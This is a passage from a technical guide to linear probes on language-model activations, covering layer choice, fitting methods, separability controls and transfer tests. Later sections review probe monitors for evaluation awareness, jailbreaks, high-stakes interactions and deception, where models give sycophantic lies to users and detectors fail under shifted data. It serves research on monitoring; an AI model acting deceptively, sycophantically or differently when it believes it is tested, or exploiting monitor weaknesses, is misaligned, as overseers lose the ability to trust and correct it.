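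Marks and Tegmark narrowed down which activations to use by testing how they affected the model's answers. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending with the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved its activations. They then replaced "Toronto" with "Chicago", swapped in one saved activation at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations had a large effect in three places, which were the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point where the model gives its answer. They chose the end of the statement because activations there can reflect the whole statement but come before the answer. For this model, they used the activation at the full stop in layer 15. The largest differences between activations at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" clustered together.

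Other concepts are easiest to decode at other positions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to detect whether a model takes its prompt for a test, and the best position was just before the model began its reasoning. Even there, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks. Further into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two benchmarks but reached 0.70 or more on another. For hallucinations, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a finding that the best position is the token that contains the exact answer. A deployed detector can't use that position, because locating the token requires knowing the correct answer.

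The choice of token position sometimes matters less than these results suggest. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used the end of the user's message for Gemma and the last token of the prompt for Qwen. But in the middle-to-late layers, probes trained at different positions pointed in almost the same direction, so changing the position gained little.

An investigator can also average over all token positions instead of choosing one, and the boundary is still a hyperplane because the score is linear. Using the highest token score in a text flags the text if any token is on the positive side, so the boundary for the whole text is no longer a hyperplane. This method suits a concept that appears briefly, but it is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long text because there are more tokens to score.

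Trying every combination of layer, position and fitting method takes a lot of computation and makes it more likely that the best result is due to luck. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first compared layers using one fitting method and activations averaged over tokens, then compared the other options only on the best five layers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) fits a classifier to each layer except the earliest and trains a second classifier on their scores, so it doesn't have to choose a layer. For each example, the second classifier is trained only on scores from classifiers that had not seen that example in training.

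Validation data from the same source as the training data can also lead to a poor choice of layer. Von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. This usually gave a middle layer, but for two older probes it gave layers 4 and 5. One of these probes had been trained on identical statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, which early layers can probably separate by the wording of the instructions alone. For both probes, they instead chose the layer using a separate set of role-play conversations, which gave layers 22 and 36.

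### Fitting methods

The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of examples with and without the concept, and Δ is μ₊ − μ₋. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the activations around their class averages. Its entries measure how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. For methods that minimise a loss, sᵢ = w·hᵢ + b is the score of example i, and tᵢ is +1 if the example has the concept and −1 if not.

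| Method | Direction w, or quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | w = Δ |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | w = Σ⁻¹Δ |
| LDA with a ridge penalty | w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | sum of log(1 + exp(−tᵢsᵢ)), plus λ‖w‖² |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | sum of max(0, 1 − tᵢsᵢ), plus λ‖w‖² |

LDA corrects the mean difference for the spread within the classes. If both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same Σ, then

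log [P(present | h) / P(absent | h)] = (Σ⁻¹Δ)·h + constant,

so no other boundary, flat or curved, makes fewer errors on average. Logistic regression fits the log-odds as a linear function of h without assuming Gaussian classes. Marks and Tegmark prove that for such classes, with unlimited data, it finds the same direction as LDA.

With 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate from limited data, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. The ridge penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry, which makes the matrix invertible. As λ grows, λI dominates Σ and the fitted direction moves from the LDA direction towards the mean difference.

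Logistic regression without a penalty on the size of w has a related problem when some hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly. The vector w then grows without limit and turns towards the widest-margin direction, as the token difference vectors do in the proof by Jiang and colleagues. Perfect separation is common when activations have thousands of coordinates and there are only hundreds of examples.

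An SVM with a small penalty optimizes directly for the widest margin. Its loss is zero for every example with tᵢsᵢ of at least 1, so only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the result. The six made-up activations from the first section show the difference from LDA. The direction used there, (1, −1), is the LDA direction, with d′ = 3.67 and a margin of 0.35. The widest-margin direction, (3, −2), has a larger margin of 0.42 but a smaller d′ of 3.18. Moving the outermost "present" example from (5, 1) to (9, 1) would change the LDA direction but not the widest-margin boundary.

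The penalty strength, λ, is also chosen on validation data. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tries five values from 0.01 to 100 and takes the larger one if two tie. The choice of fitting method often makes little difference to accuracy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* preferred logistic regression to the mean difference and LDA, while Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference probes did about as well as logistic regression on their larger models. The directions these methods find can differ much more than their accuracies do. The directions' effects on the model's behaviour can also differ much more, and only interventions can measure those effects.

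### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose activations have two coordinates, x and y, and each class is Gaussian. The "present" class has its mean at (1, 0) and the "absent" class at (−1, 0). In both classes, x and y each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Since y has the same distribution in both classes, y alone cannot tell them apart.

The mean difference is (2, 0), so its direction is (1, 0). Along this direction, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ = 2. With equally common classes and a threshold halfway between the means, an example is misclassified if it lies more than one standard deviation from its own class mean toward the other mean, so accuracy is about 84%.

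For LDA,

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by (2, 0) gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), so the score is x − 0.8y. The class means still score 1 and −1, because both have y = 0. But the variance within each class is now

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36,

and the standard deviation is 0.6. The means are 2/0.6 = 3.33 standard deviations apart, and accuracy rises to about 95%. A ridge penalty gives a result in between.

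| Direction | Standard deviation within a class | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference: (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 84% |
| LDA with ridge penalty λ = 1: (1, −0.4) | 0.72 | 2.77 | 92% |
| LDA: (1, −0.8) | 0.60 | 3.33 | 95% |

The coordinate y helps because it measures most of the noise in x. For example, a "present" activation at (−0.2, −1.5) has an x coordinate on the wrong side of zero. But its y is very low, and x tends to be low in both classes when y is low. Subtracting 0.8y corrects for this and gives a score of −0.2 + 1.2 = 1, which is on the correct side.

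This correction depends on the correlation staying the same. If x and y were uncorrelated in new data, the score x − 0.8y would have a standard deviation of 1.28, and its accuracy would fall to about 78%, below the 84% of the plain mean difference. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the Σ⁻¹ correction only when testing on the dataset they had trained on, and used the uncorrected mean difference on all other datasets.

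### Why the weights are not a map of the concept

The LDA probe gives y almost as much weight as x, though the classes do not differ in y. Anyone who used the weights to locate the concept would wrongly conclude that y carries it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier gives the two electrodes weights of equal size. A surgeon who used those weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

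The misleading weight can even be the largest. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, LDA gives the channel in which the classes do not differ twice the weight of the channel in which they do.

Haufe and colleagues also give a correction, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. The result, which they call an activation pattern, is proportional to each coordinate's covariance with the probe's score. In the worked example, the covariance matrix is [2, 0.8; 0.8, 1], and multiplying it by the weights (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which has no y component. For LDA, the pattern always points along the difference between the class means.

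They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which they knew where the signal was. The weights from logistic regression had a correlation with the true pattern of 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. A penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero gave 0.65, so the non-zero weights don't reliably show where the signal is either. After the correction, all the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

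For language models, the warning applies mainly to directions, because single coordinates of a residual stream mean little, whereas an electrode has a fixed place on the head. The mean difference is the average shift in activations when the concept is present, while the probe direction is used to detect that shift amid other variation. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the best direction for reading a feature likewise differed from the one that stored it.

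The mean difference also picks up other properties that vary with the concept in the dataset. If the true statements are longer than the false ones, for example, it includes the effect of length. Haufe and colleagues point out that their correction cannot separate signals that occur together. The mean difference also depends on how the examples are worded. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for the same behaviours and found that their mean-difference vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well for steering.

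## Ruling out separation caused by high dimension

A probe can classify every training example correctly without having found anything related to the concept. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and in that many dimensions some hyperplane will separate a few thousand examples even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore need checks that distinguish a real difference between the classes from separation that results only from the number of dimensions.

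### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can separate

There are 2ᴺ ways to give each of N points one of two labels. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin of d-dimensional space can separate:

C(N, d) = 2 × Σ binom(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1,

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The underlying geometry is older. Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved the result for two and three dimensions in 1826.

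The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that no set of d or fewer points is linearly dependent. Random points satisfy this condition with probability one, while a dataset with duplicates violates it.

The bias b lets a probe's hyperplane lie away from the origin. Appending a 1 to every activation turns b into one more weight, so the bias counts as one extra dimension. For four points in the plane, d is 3, and C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings are linearly separable. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are XOR and its reverse.

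The count grows by one point at a time. When a new point joins N others, each separable labelling of the old points extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through that point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) labellings extend both ways, and

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

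For the fourth point in the plane, this gives 8 + 6 = 14 again.

Activations of width 4,096 give d = 4,097 when the bias is included. Every labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position is separable, and at 8,194 points, which is 2d, exactly half of the labellings are. The separable share falls sharply around 2d, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to 1.2% at 8,400, according to the large-N approximation in the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

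The theorem also implies that a perfect fit may not constrain predictions at all. With 4,096 training examples and one new activation, every labelling of the 4,097 points is separable, so some hyperplanes that fit the training set perfectly put the new activation on the positive side and others put it on the negative side. The probe's accuracy on new examples depends on which hyperplane the fitting method picks and on whether the activations really differ with the concept.

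### Held-out examples and shuffled labels

If the labels are random, accuracy on held-out examples averages 50% however well the probe fits the training set. Held-out accuracy well above chance therefore rules out high dimension as the whole explanation. The accuracy could still come from something else that the training and test examples share, such as particular words, a difference in length, or the near-copies described earlier.

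For a shuffled-label control, researchers shuffle the training labels, refit the probe in the same way, and score it against the true test labels. This shows how much accuracy comes from the fitting procedure and class balance alone. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions reached 63.6% accuracy on held-out descriptions when trained on the real labels and 10.6% when trained on shuffled ones. Guessing gives 10%.

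The shuffled-label control is easy to pass. Shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and everything in the activations, including confounds, so a probe that relied entirely on a few telltale words would also fall to chance. Shuffling can hide leakage from near-copies split between the training and test sets, because it often gives the two copies different labels, and matching a test example to its copy then no longer helps.

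### Control tasks and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a harder test, in which the random labels carry over from the training data to the test data. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If the tag drawn for "cat" was "preposition", then "cat" was labeled a preposition in every training and test sentence.

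The network can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the tag that goes with it. The best possible score is the share of test words that also appear in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity means the probe could have scored well on the real task by memorising words.

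They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, and an untrained recurrent network that received the same word embeddings. The MLP probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
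| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising. The linear probe also memorises a lot, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random tags. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 cut this to 64.0% and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.2 points. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, randomly zeroes numbers during training, and it slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity.

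The untrained network tests a different explanation, that the architecture and the input embeddings produce the separability without any learning. A linear probe scores 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, which fits this explanation, but the selectivities are much further apart. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easy to read from the untrained network and is enough to guess most tags. Identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so they infer that the probe there must rely more on something ELMo learned. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the control task measures how easily the probe can memorise words and doesn't identify what the probe uses instead.

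Control tasks suit concepts that belong to single words. For a property of whole statements, a similar control could group statements by template or topic and give each group one random label. Each group would need statements in both the training and test sets.

### What the text alone can predict

A text-only classifier uses the same examples and labels as the probe but no activations. It tests whether the wording alone predicts the label. The emotion study used TF-IDF features, which count words and give more weight to those that are rare in other texts. This classifier scored 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5%. Word counts thus account for 44.6 of the 53.6 percentage points by which the layer-11 probe beats guessing, so the layers seem to add about 9 points of accuracy.

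The comparison is more informative when the test set contains misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's query requires. On the ordinary test set, the probe's joint accuracy across the labelling scheme was 94.0%, compared with 83.3% for a classifier that counts words. On 220 queries written to contain deceptive surface cues, the probe scored 60.5% and the word-count classifier 38.6%. The probe's lead roughly doubled, which is good evidence that it uses more than word counts. But its accuracy fell by about 34 points, so it may rely partly on the same cues, or the deceptive queries may be harder for other reasons.

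Since the activations contain no information that the text lacks, a strong enough text classifier could match any probe. The control shows only whether a simple classifier can predict the label from the wording.

### Three controls in a study of blame

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) combined a text-only classifier with shuffled labels and random projections. They studied how language models assign responsibility and blame, and probed for five properties that psychologists think matter to people's judgments: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control over the outcome, and obligation to prevent it. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are inside one of them, but the platoon leader and a soldier do. The model judges each person separately, so the same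 story gives different labels for foreknowledge.

For constructed stories like this one, they trained the probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on an eighth. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, probes for intention and obligation approached 90% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes, so guessing gives 50%). Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% in all five models.

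For the random-projection control, Yu and colleagues multiplied each activation by a random matrix that reduced it to 64 numbers. With 64 coordinates and a bias, the number of examples at which half of all labellings are separable drops to 130. A probe that still succeeds on the projected activations does not depend on thousands of free weights. The full probes generally did better than the projected ones, but this does not show that they overfitted, because a random projection also discards real information about the concept. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the control as a test of compression and not as a chance baseline.

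The probes beat the text-only control, a TF-IDF classifier, in most layers of the three larger models, but not in every model and layer. Yu and colleagues built the control's features from the scenario text alone, which is the same for everyone in a story, whereas the activations also reflect a question about one person. The control therefore has to give the same answer on foreknowledge for the general and the soldier. Adding the question to its input would make the comparison fairer.

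The main probes also read activations from just before the model's final answer, after it had written out its reasoning, so they could have detected a property that the model had already stated. Yu and colleagues tested this by moving the probes to the last token of the prompt. Average balanced accuracy was 73.8% there and 71.1% at the later position, so the written reasoning does not explain the result.

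### What random directions cannot rule out

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, asked whether models internally distinguish being tested from ordinary use. They computed the mean difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then projected onto this direction 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models.

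As a control, Heidari and colleagues replaced the direction with random ones, which averaged about 0.5 at every layer, with little spread. They concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness, but the control does not support that conclusion.

Random directions give an average AUROC of 0.5 however much the two datasets differ, because a direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and reversing a direction changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A. The small spread around 0.5 is more informative, but high dimension can also produce it. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a dataset, and longer prompts shift the average by 10 along one direction. That direction separates long prompts from short ones almost perfectly. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/64 with it, so the averages along the random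 direction are about 0.16 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.54 or 0.46. This control therefore can't distinguish a direction that measures only prompt length from one that measures "being tested".

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these properties because the 16 pairs hold them fixed. This is a better argument than the control, but a direction fitted on matched pairs can still overlap with style or topic, and some overlap is enough to separate datasets that differ greatly in both.

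One of their results points to such an overlap. For Nemotron3-49B, they also averaged the scores over all tokens in the prompt. The AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3, which means that MASK prompts scored as more like ordinary use than real conversations did. A threshold set on two other benchmarks had the two classes reversed on MASK. If the direction measured only whether the model was being tested, its sign should not depend on which test is used. Datasets matched for topic, style and length would be a more direct check, and testing on new kinds of data can reveal other confounds.

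Random directions are more useful as a baseline for a weak effect. Heidari and colleagues also tested whether a prompt's score on their direction predicted how much the model's output mentioned being tested, as judged by another language model. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B. The highest correlation from random directions over ten seeds was 0.134 for that model. In four of the six models, the random directions did better than the fitted one. Without this baseline, some of the small correlations could have been mistaken for evidence of a link.

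### Manifold capacity

Accuracy is 100% for every perfectly separated dataset, including those that are separable only because there are so many dimensions. Manifold capacity distinguishes between these datasets by measuring how few dimensions are enough to separate the classes. Here a "manifold" is the set of activations in one class.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define the capacity of two classes as 2/N\*, where N\* is roughly the number of dimensions that a random projection must keep for the classes to stay separable. To compute it, multiply each activation xᵢ by its label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. A hyperplane through the origin separates the classes if all the products yᵢxᵢ lie on one side of it. Let V be the cone of all sums of these products with nonnegative weights. Then

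N\* = E‖Π(t)‖²,

where t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, Π(t) is the point of V closest to t, and E is the average over t.

At one extreme, all the products point in the same direction, so V is a single ray, N\* is ½ and the capacity is 4. At the other, 256 activations are all at right angles to one another, so N\* is 128 and the capacity is about 0.016, whatever the labels. An N\* of 128 agrees with Cover's count that half of all labellings of 256 points are separable in 128 dimensions. A hyperplane separates the classes perfectly in both extreme cases, so training accuracy would be 100%.

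Chun and colleagues measured capacity as Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated nested logical expressions step by step, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". Their main dataset had 256 expressions with 31 operations each, and the model got every operation right in 98% of the expressions. They grouped the layer-20 activations at fixed points in the written solution by whether a particular operation's result was true or false.

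The capacity for an operation's result rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation used the result. This second rise persisted when the prompt made the model write asterisks in place of the logical expression, so the rise did not just reflect preparation to write the earlier result again. Chun and colleagues found similar rises and falls in two other models, and in a task of checking a written description of an applicant against eligibility rules.

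Linear probe accuracy for the earlier result stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations, but the result's capacity fell to near the level for random labels. Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as "retention" (the activations still contain the result) and high capacity as "readiness" (the result is arranged for the model to use). They suggest that the model moves old results out of the way to make room for the current computation.

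The two measures can disagree because a probe is fitted to find the best direction, while capacity depends on how separable the classes remain, on average, after a random projection. If a result shifts the activations slightly along a direction with little other variation, a probe can find it easily, but a random projection mixes it with much larger variation from other directions. Low capacity therefore doesn't establish that the model has stopped using a result. Training fits the weights of later layers to particular directions, much as it does for a probe, so those layers might still be able to read the result. Capacity is also measured without held-out examples and can't distinguish the intended concept from a confound that varies with it. Interventions are needed to test whether the model stops using a result when its capacity falls.

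## Testing the boundary on different data

A boundary can pass every check on its own dataset and still track a confound, such as topic, format or wording, that occurs along with the concept. For example, if every harmful request in a dataset is a question and every harmless one is a command, a probe could be detecting either harm or phrasing. Finding out which requires data that includes harmful commands or harmless questions.

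### How a companion takes over the boundary

Suppose an activation is h = cu + kv. Here c is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, k does the same for the companion, and the vectors u and v are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. In the training data c always equals k, so the mean-difference direction is u + v, up to scale. The score along it is

(u + v)·(cu + kv) = c + 4k,

which is 5 or −5 for every training example. If the companion is unrelated to the concept in new data, the sign of the score still follows k, and half the examples land on the wrong side. If the companion appears exactly when the concept is absent, all of them do, and the AUROC is 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore suggests a companion whose relation to the concept has reversed, as can happen when truth probes meet negated statements.

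In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive reasoning and one for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the benchmark with 100% accuracy too, which was unavoidable because both sets of labels grouped the questions in the same way.

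Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each activation from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explains all of the separation, but the design can't support that. Subtracting whatever the benchmark predicts makes the average activation nearly the same for all three reasoning types, so it removes any linear trace of reasoning type along with the format. Accuracy would have dropped just as much if the model did represent deduction separately. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents reasoning types, but it leaves open whether the model does.

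Testing whether a probe detects a concept or a feature that usually accompanies it requires examples of every combination of the two. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applied this approach to probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested. Benchmark prompts usually have a structured layout and ordinary prompts don't, so the study used a two-by-two dataset and rewritten prompts to partly separate context from format. On Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes responded mostly to the benchmark layout and failed to generalise across free-form prompts. This result adds to the doubts about the direction that Heidari and colleagues found, although it covers only one model.

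### A transfer test

A transfer test fits the boundary on one source of data and applies it unchanged to others.

1. Choose test sources that keep the definition of the concept but change its likely companions, such as topic, format, author and length. (Length matters because probes in production have failed on long contexts.)
2. Fit the direction on the training source, and use validation data from that source to choose the layer, token position and threshold. Freeze all of these, along with any means and standard deviations used for rescaling.
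3. Compute the AUROC separately on each test source. Pooling the sources would mix differences between them into the ranking.
4. Apply the frozen threshold and count the errors. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), compares the intended false-positive rate with the realised one, meaning the share of new negative examples that the detector flags.
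5. Fit a fresh probe on each test source for comparison. If the fresh probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the concept is linearly decodable there but the old boundary misses it.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) made this last kind of comparison across 18 datasets. It measured how close a transferred probe came to the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the target dataset. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results for the frozen direction and the refitted probes side by side before attributing a difference between conditions to a change in the model's representation.

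Using the same layer for every data source is a restriction, but choosing a new one for each source would hide some failures. The restriction may not be severe. Lee and colleagues cite *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025), a study of how probing and steering generalise across scenarios, as evidence that one middle layer works best across several behaviours. A layer that suits several concepts is a sensible default, but a boundary fitted there in one scenario may still fail in another.

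### Ranking errors and threshold errors

AUROC and threshold errors should be reported separately because a change of data can affect one without the other. If every activation in the new source shifts by the same vector s, every score changes by w·s. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC does too, but the original threshold is now off by w·s.

For example, suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0 for "absent" and 3 for "present". A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false positives.

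| New data | AUROC | False positives | Positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training source | 0.98 | 5% | 91% |
| All scores 1 higher | 0.98 | 26% | 99% |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.98 | 0.4% | 64% |
| "Present" scores 2 lower | 0.76 | 5% | 26% |

In the last row, the false-positive rate is exactly as intended, but the probe misses most positives because the classes now overlap. Moving the threshold completely fixes the problem in the two rows above, but it cannot fix this overlap.

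A large shift at right angles to w does no harm, so the distance the activations have moved is only a rough warning. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared the activations of images in two image classifiers with the average pattern for Indian road scenes. Turkish road scenes were consistently further from this pattern than other Indian ones. But standing cats were about as close to a sleeping-cat pattern as sleeping cats were. This check needs no labels for the concept, but it doesn't show whether a particular boundary will fail.

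*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) provides the most thorough evidence that thresholds transfer less well than directions. The study fitted a direction and a threshold for compliance in each of 20 domains and tested them in every other domain, giving 380 pairs. AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, and no pair was below 0.79. When the threshold was set to give 5% false positives in the original domain, the median rate in other domains was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26%. With a threshold midway between the classes, average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, but in some cases it was as low as 0.556.

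Probes for medical questions have the same problem. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from wrong answers in textbook style. On Gemma-2-2B, AUROC was 0.733 for textbook wording and 0.753 for patients' wording, so the probe ranked answers about equally well in both. But a threshold tuned on one style didn't transfer to another, even where AUROC did. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold for classifiers of malicious prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another.

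If the ranking holds, an investigator can keep the direction and reset only the threshold. Setting the threshold for a target false-positive rate requires only negative examples from the new source, which helps when positives are rare.

### Two cases where the direction transferred

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, meaning those where the model's output could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, attempts to provoke harmful replies, and requests that involve software tools. GPT-4o wrote the training data, and its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first, then write queries about them in varied styles and languages. They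 also removed examples that a word-count classifier could label from words such as "trivial".

The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the outside data. The most effective kind weighted tokens by a learned rule, so its boundary for a whole text was not a hyperplane. A linear probe that averaged over tokens did nearly as well.

This is good evidence that the probes transfer across topic and style, but the test was easier than ordinary use because McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous conversations. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned to match how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although human checks mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers' filtering also left in some wording that was merely correlated with high stakes. The best probe flagged a question about collecting a food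 delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency".

Despite its high AUROC, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. The probe's scores also weren't well calibrated across datasets. When choosing which conversations to pass to a monitor that uses more compute, McKenzie and colleagues therefore picked those closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes noticeably.

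Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, report even stronger transfer between two sets of mathematics problems. They inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the written reasoning of four models. The models often reached a wrong result in their reasoning but still gave the correct final answer. The researchers compared these runs with runs on the same questions without inserted errors, averaging the activations over the final answer. Both groups answered correctly, so the probe's label was whether the reasoning contained an inserted error, not whether the answer was correct.

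Probes fitted on GSM8K (school word problems) had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on that dataset and 0.996 to 1.000 on the harder MATH500. The offset also transferred to MATH500, where expected calibration error (the average gap between a probe's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies) was at most 0.026.

However, GPT-5 wrote the inserted errors for both datasets from the same instructions. Any trace of the corrupted text would therefore correlate with the label in both, and this transfer test can't rule out that the probe detects that trace. To address this concern, Phan and colleagues compared runs that recovered from an error with runs that didn't, and found that their activations differed even though both contained corrupted reasoning. The activations therefore contain more than a trace of corruption, but the comparison doesn't show which difference the transferred probe uses.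 Recovered and unrecovered runs also differ in whether the final answer is right. Applying the frozen probe to the models' own errors would be more convincing, but recoveries from those are rare, occurring in at most 1.9% of runs in any model.

### Probes for deception

The evidence on deception is more divided. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be deceptive in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which McKenzie and colleagues cite as showing reliable detection across diverse datasets. But an instruction to deceive differs from a lie, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that probes trained on such instructions did not rank actual lying consistently in a game where the model wrote its own responses.

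In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested transfer more broadly in Llama-3.3-70B by training probes on five types of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own type and transferred well to the others. The probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

One kind was sycophantic lying. The model first answered a science or mathematics question without context, then answered it again for a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the new answer counted as a lie. Each lie was matched with an example that had the same question and user biography, but in which the model kept its original answer. This makes it hard to attribute the failure to differences in topic.

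The other kind was "expectation-inverted" lying, in which the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement counted as a lie because it violated what the user expected. This labeling changes the concept as well as the data, so a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly should rank these examples backwards. The labeling also explains why a probe trained on these examples scored only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The sycophancy result is therefore better evidence of failed transfer.

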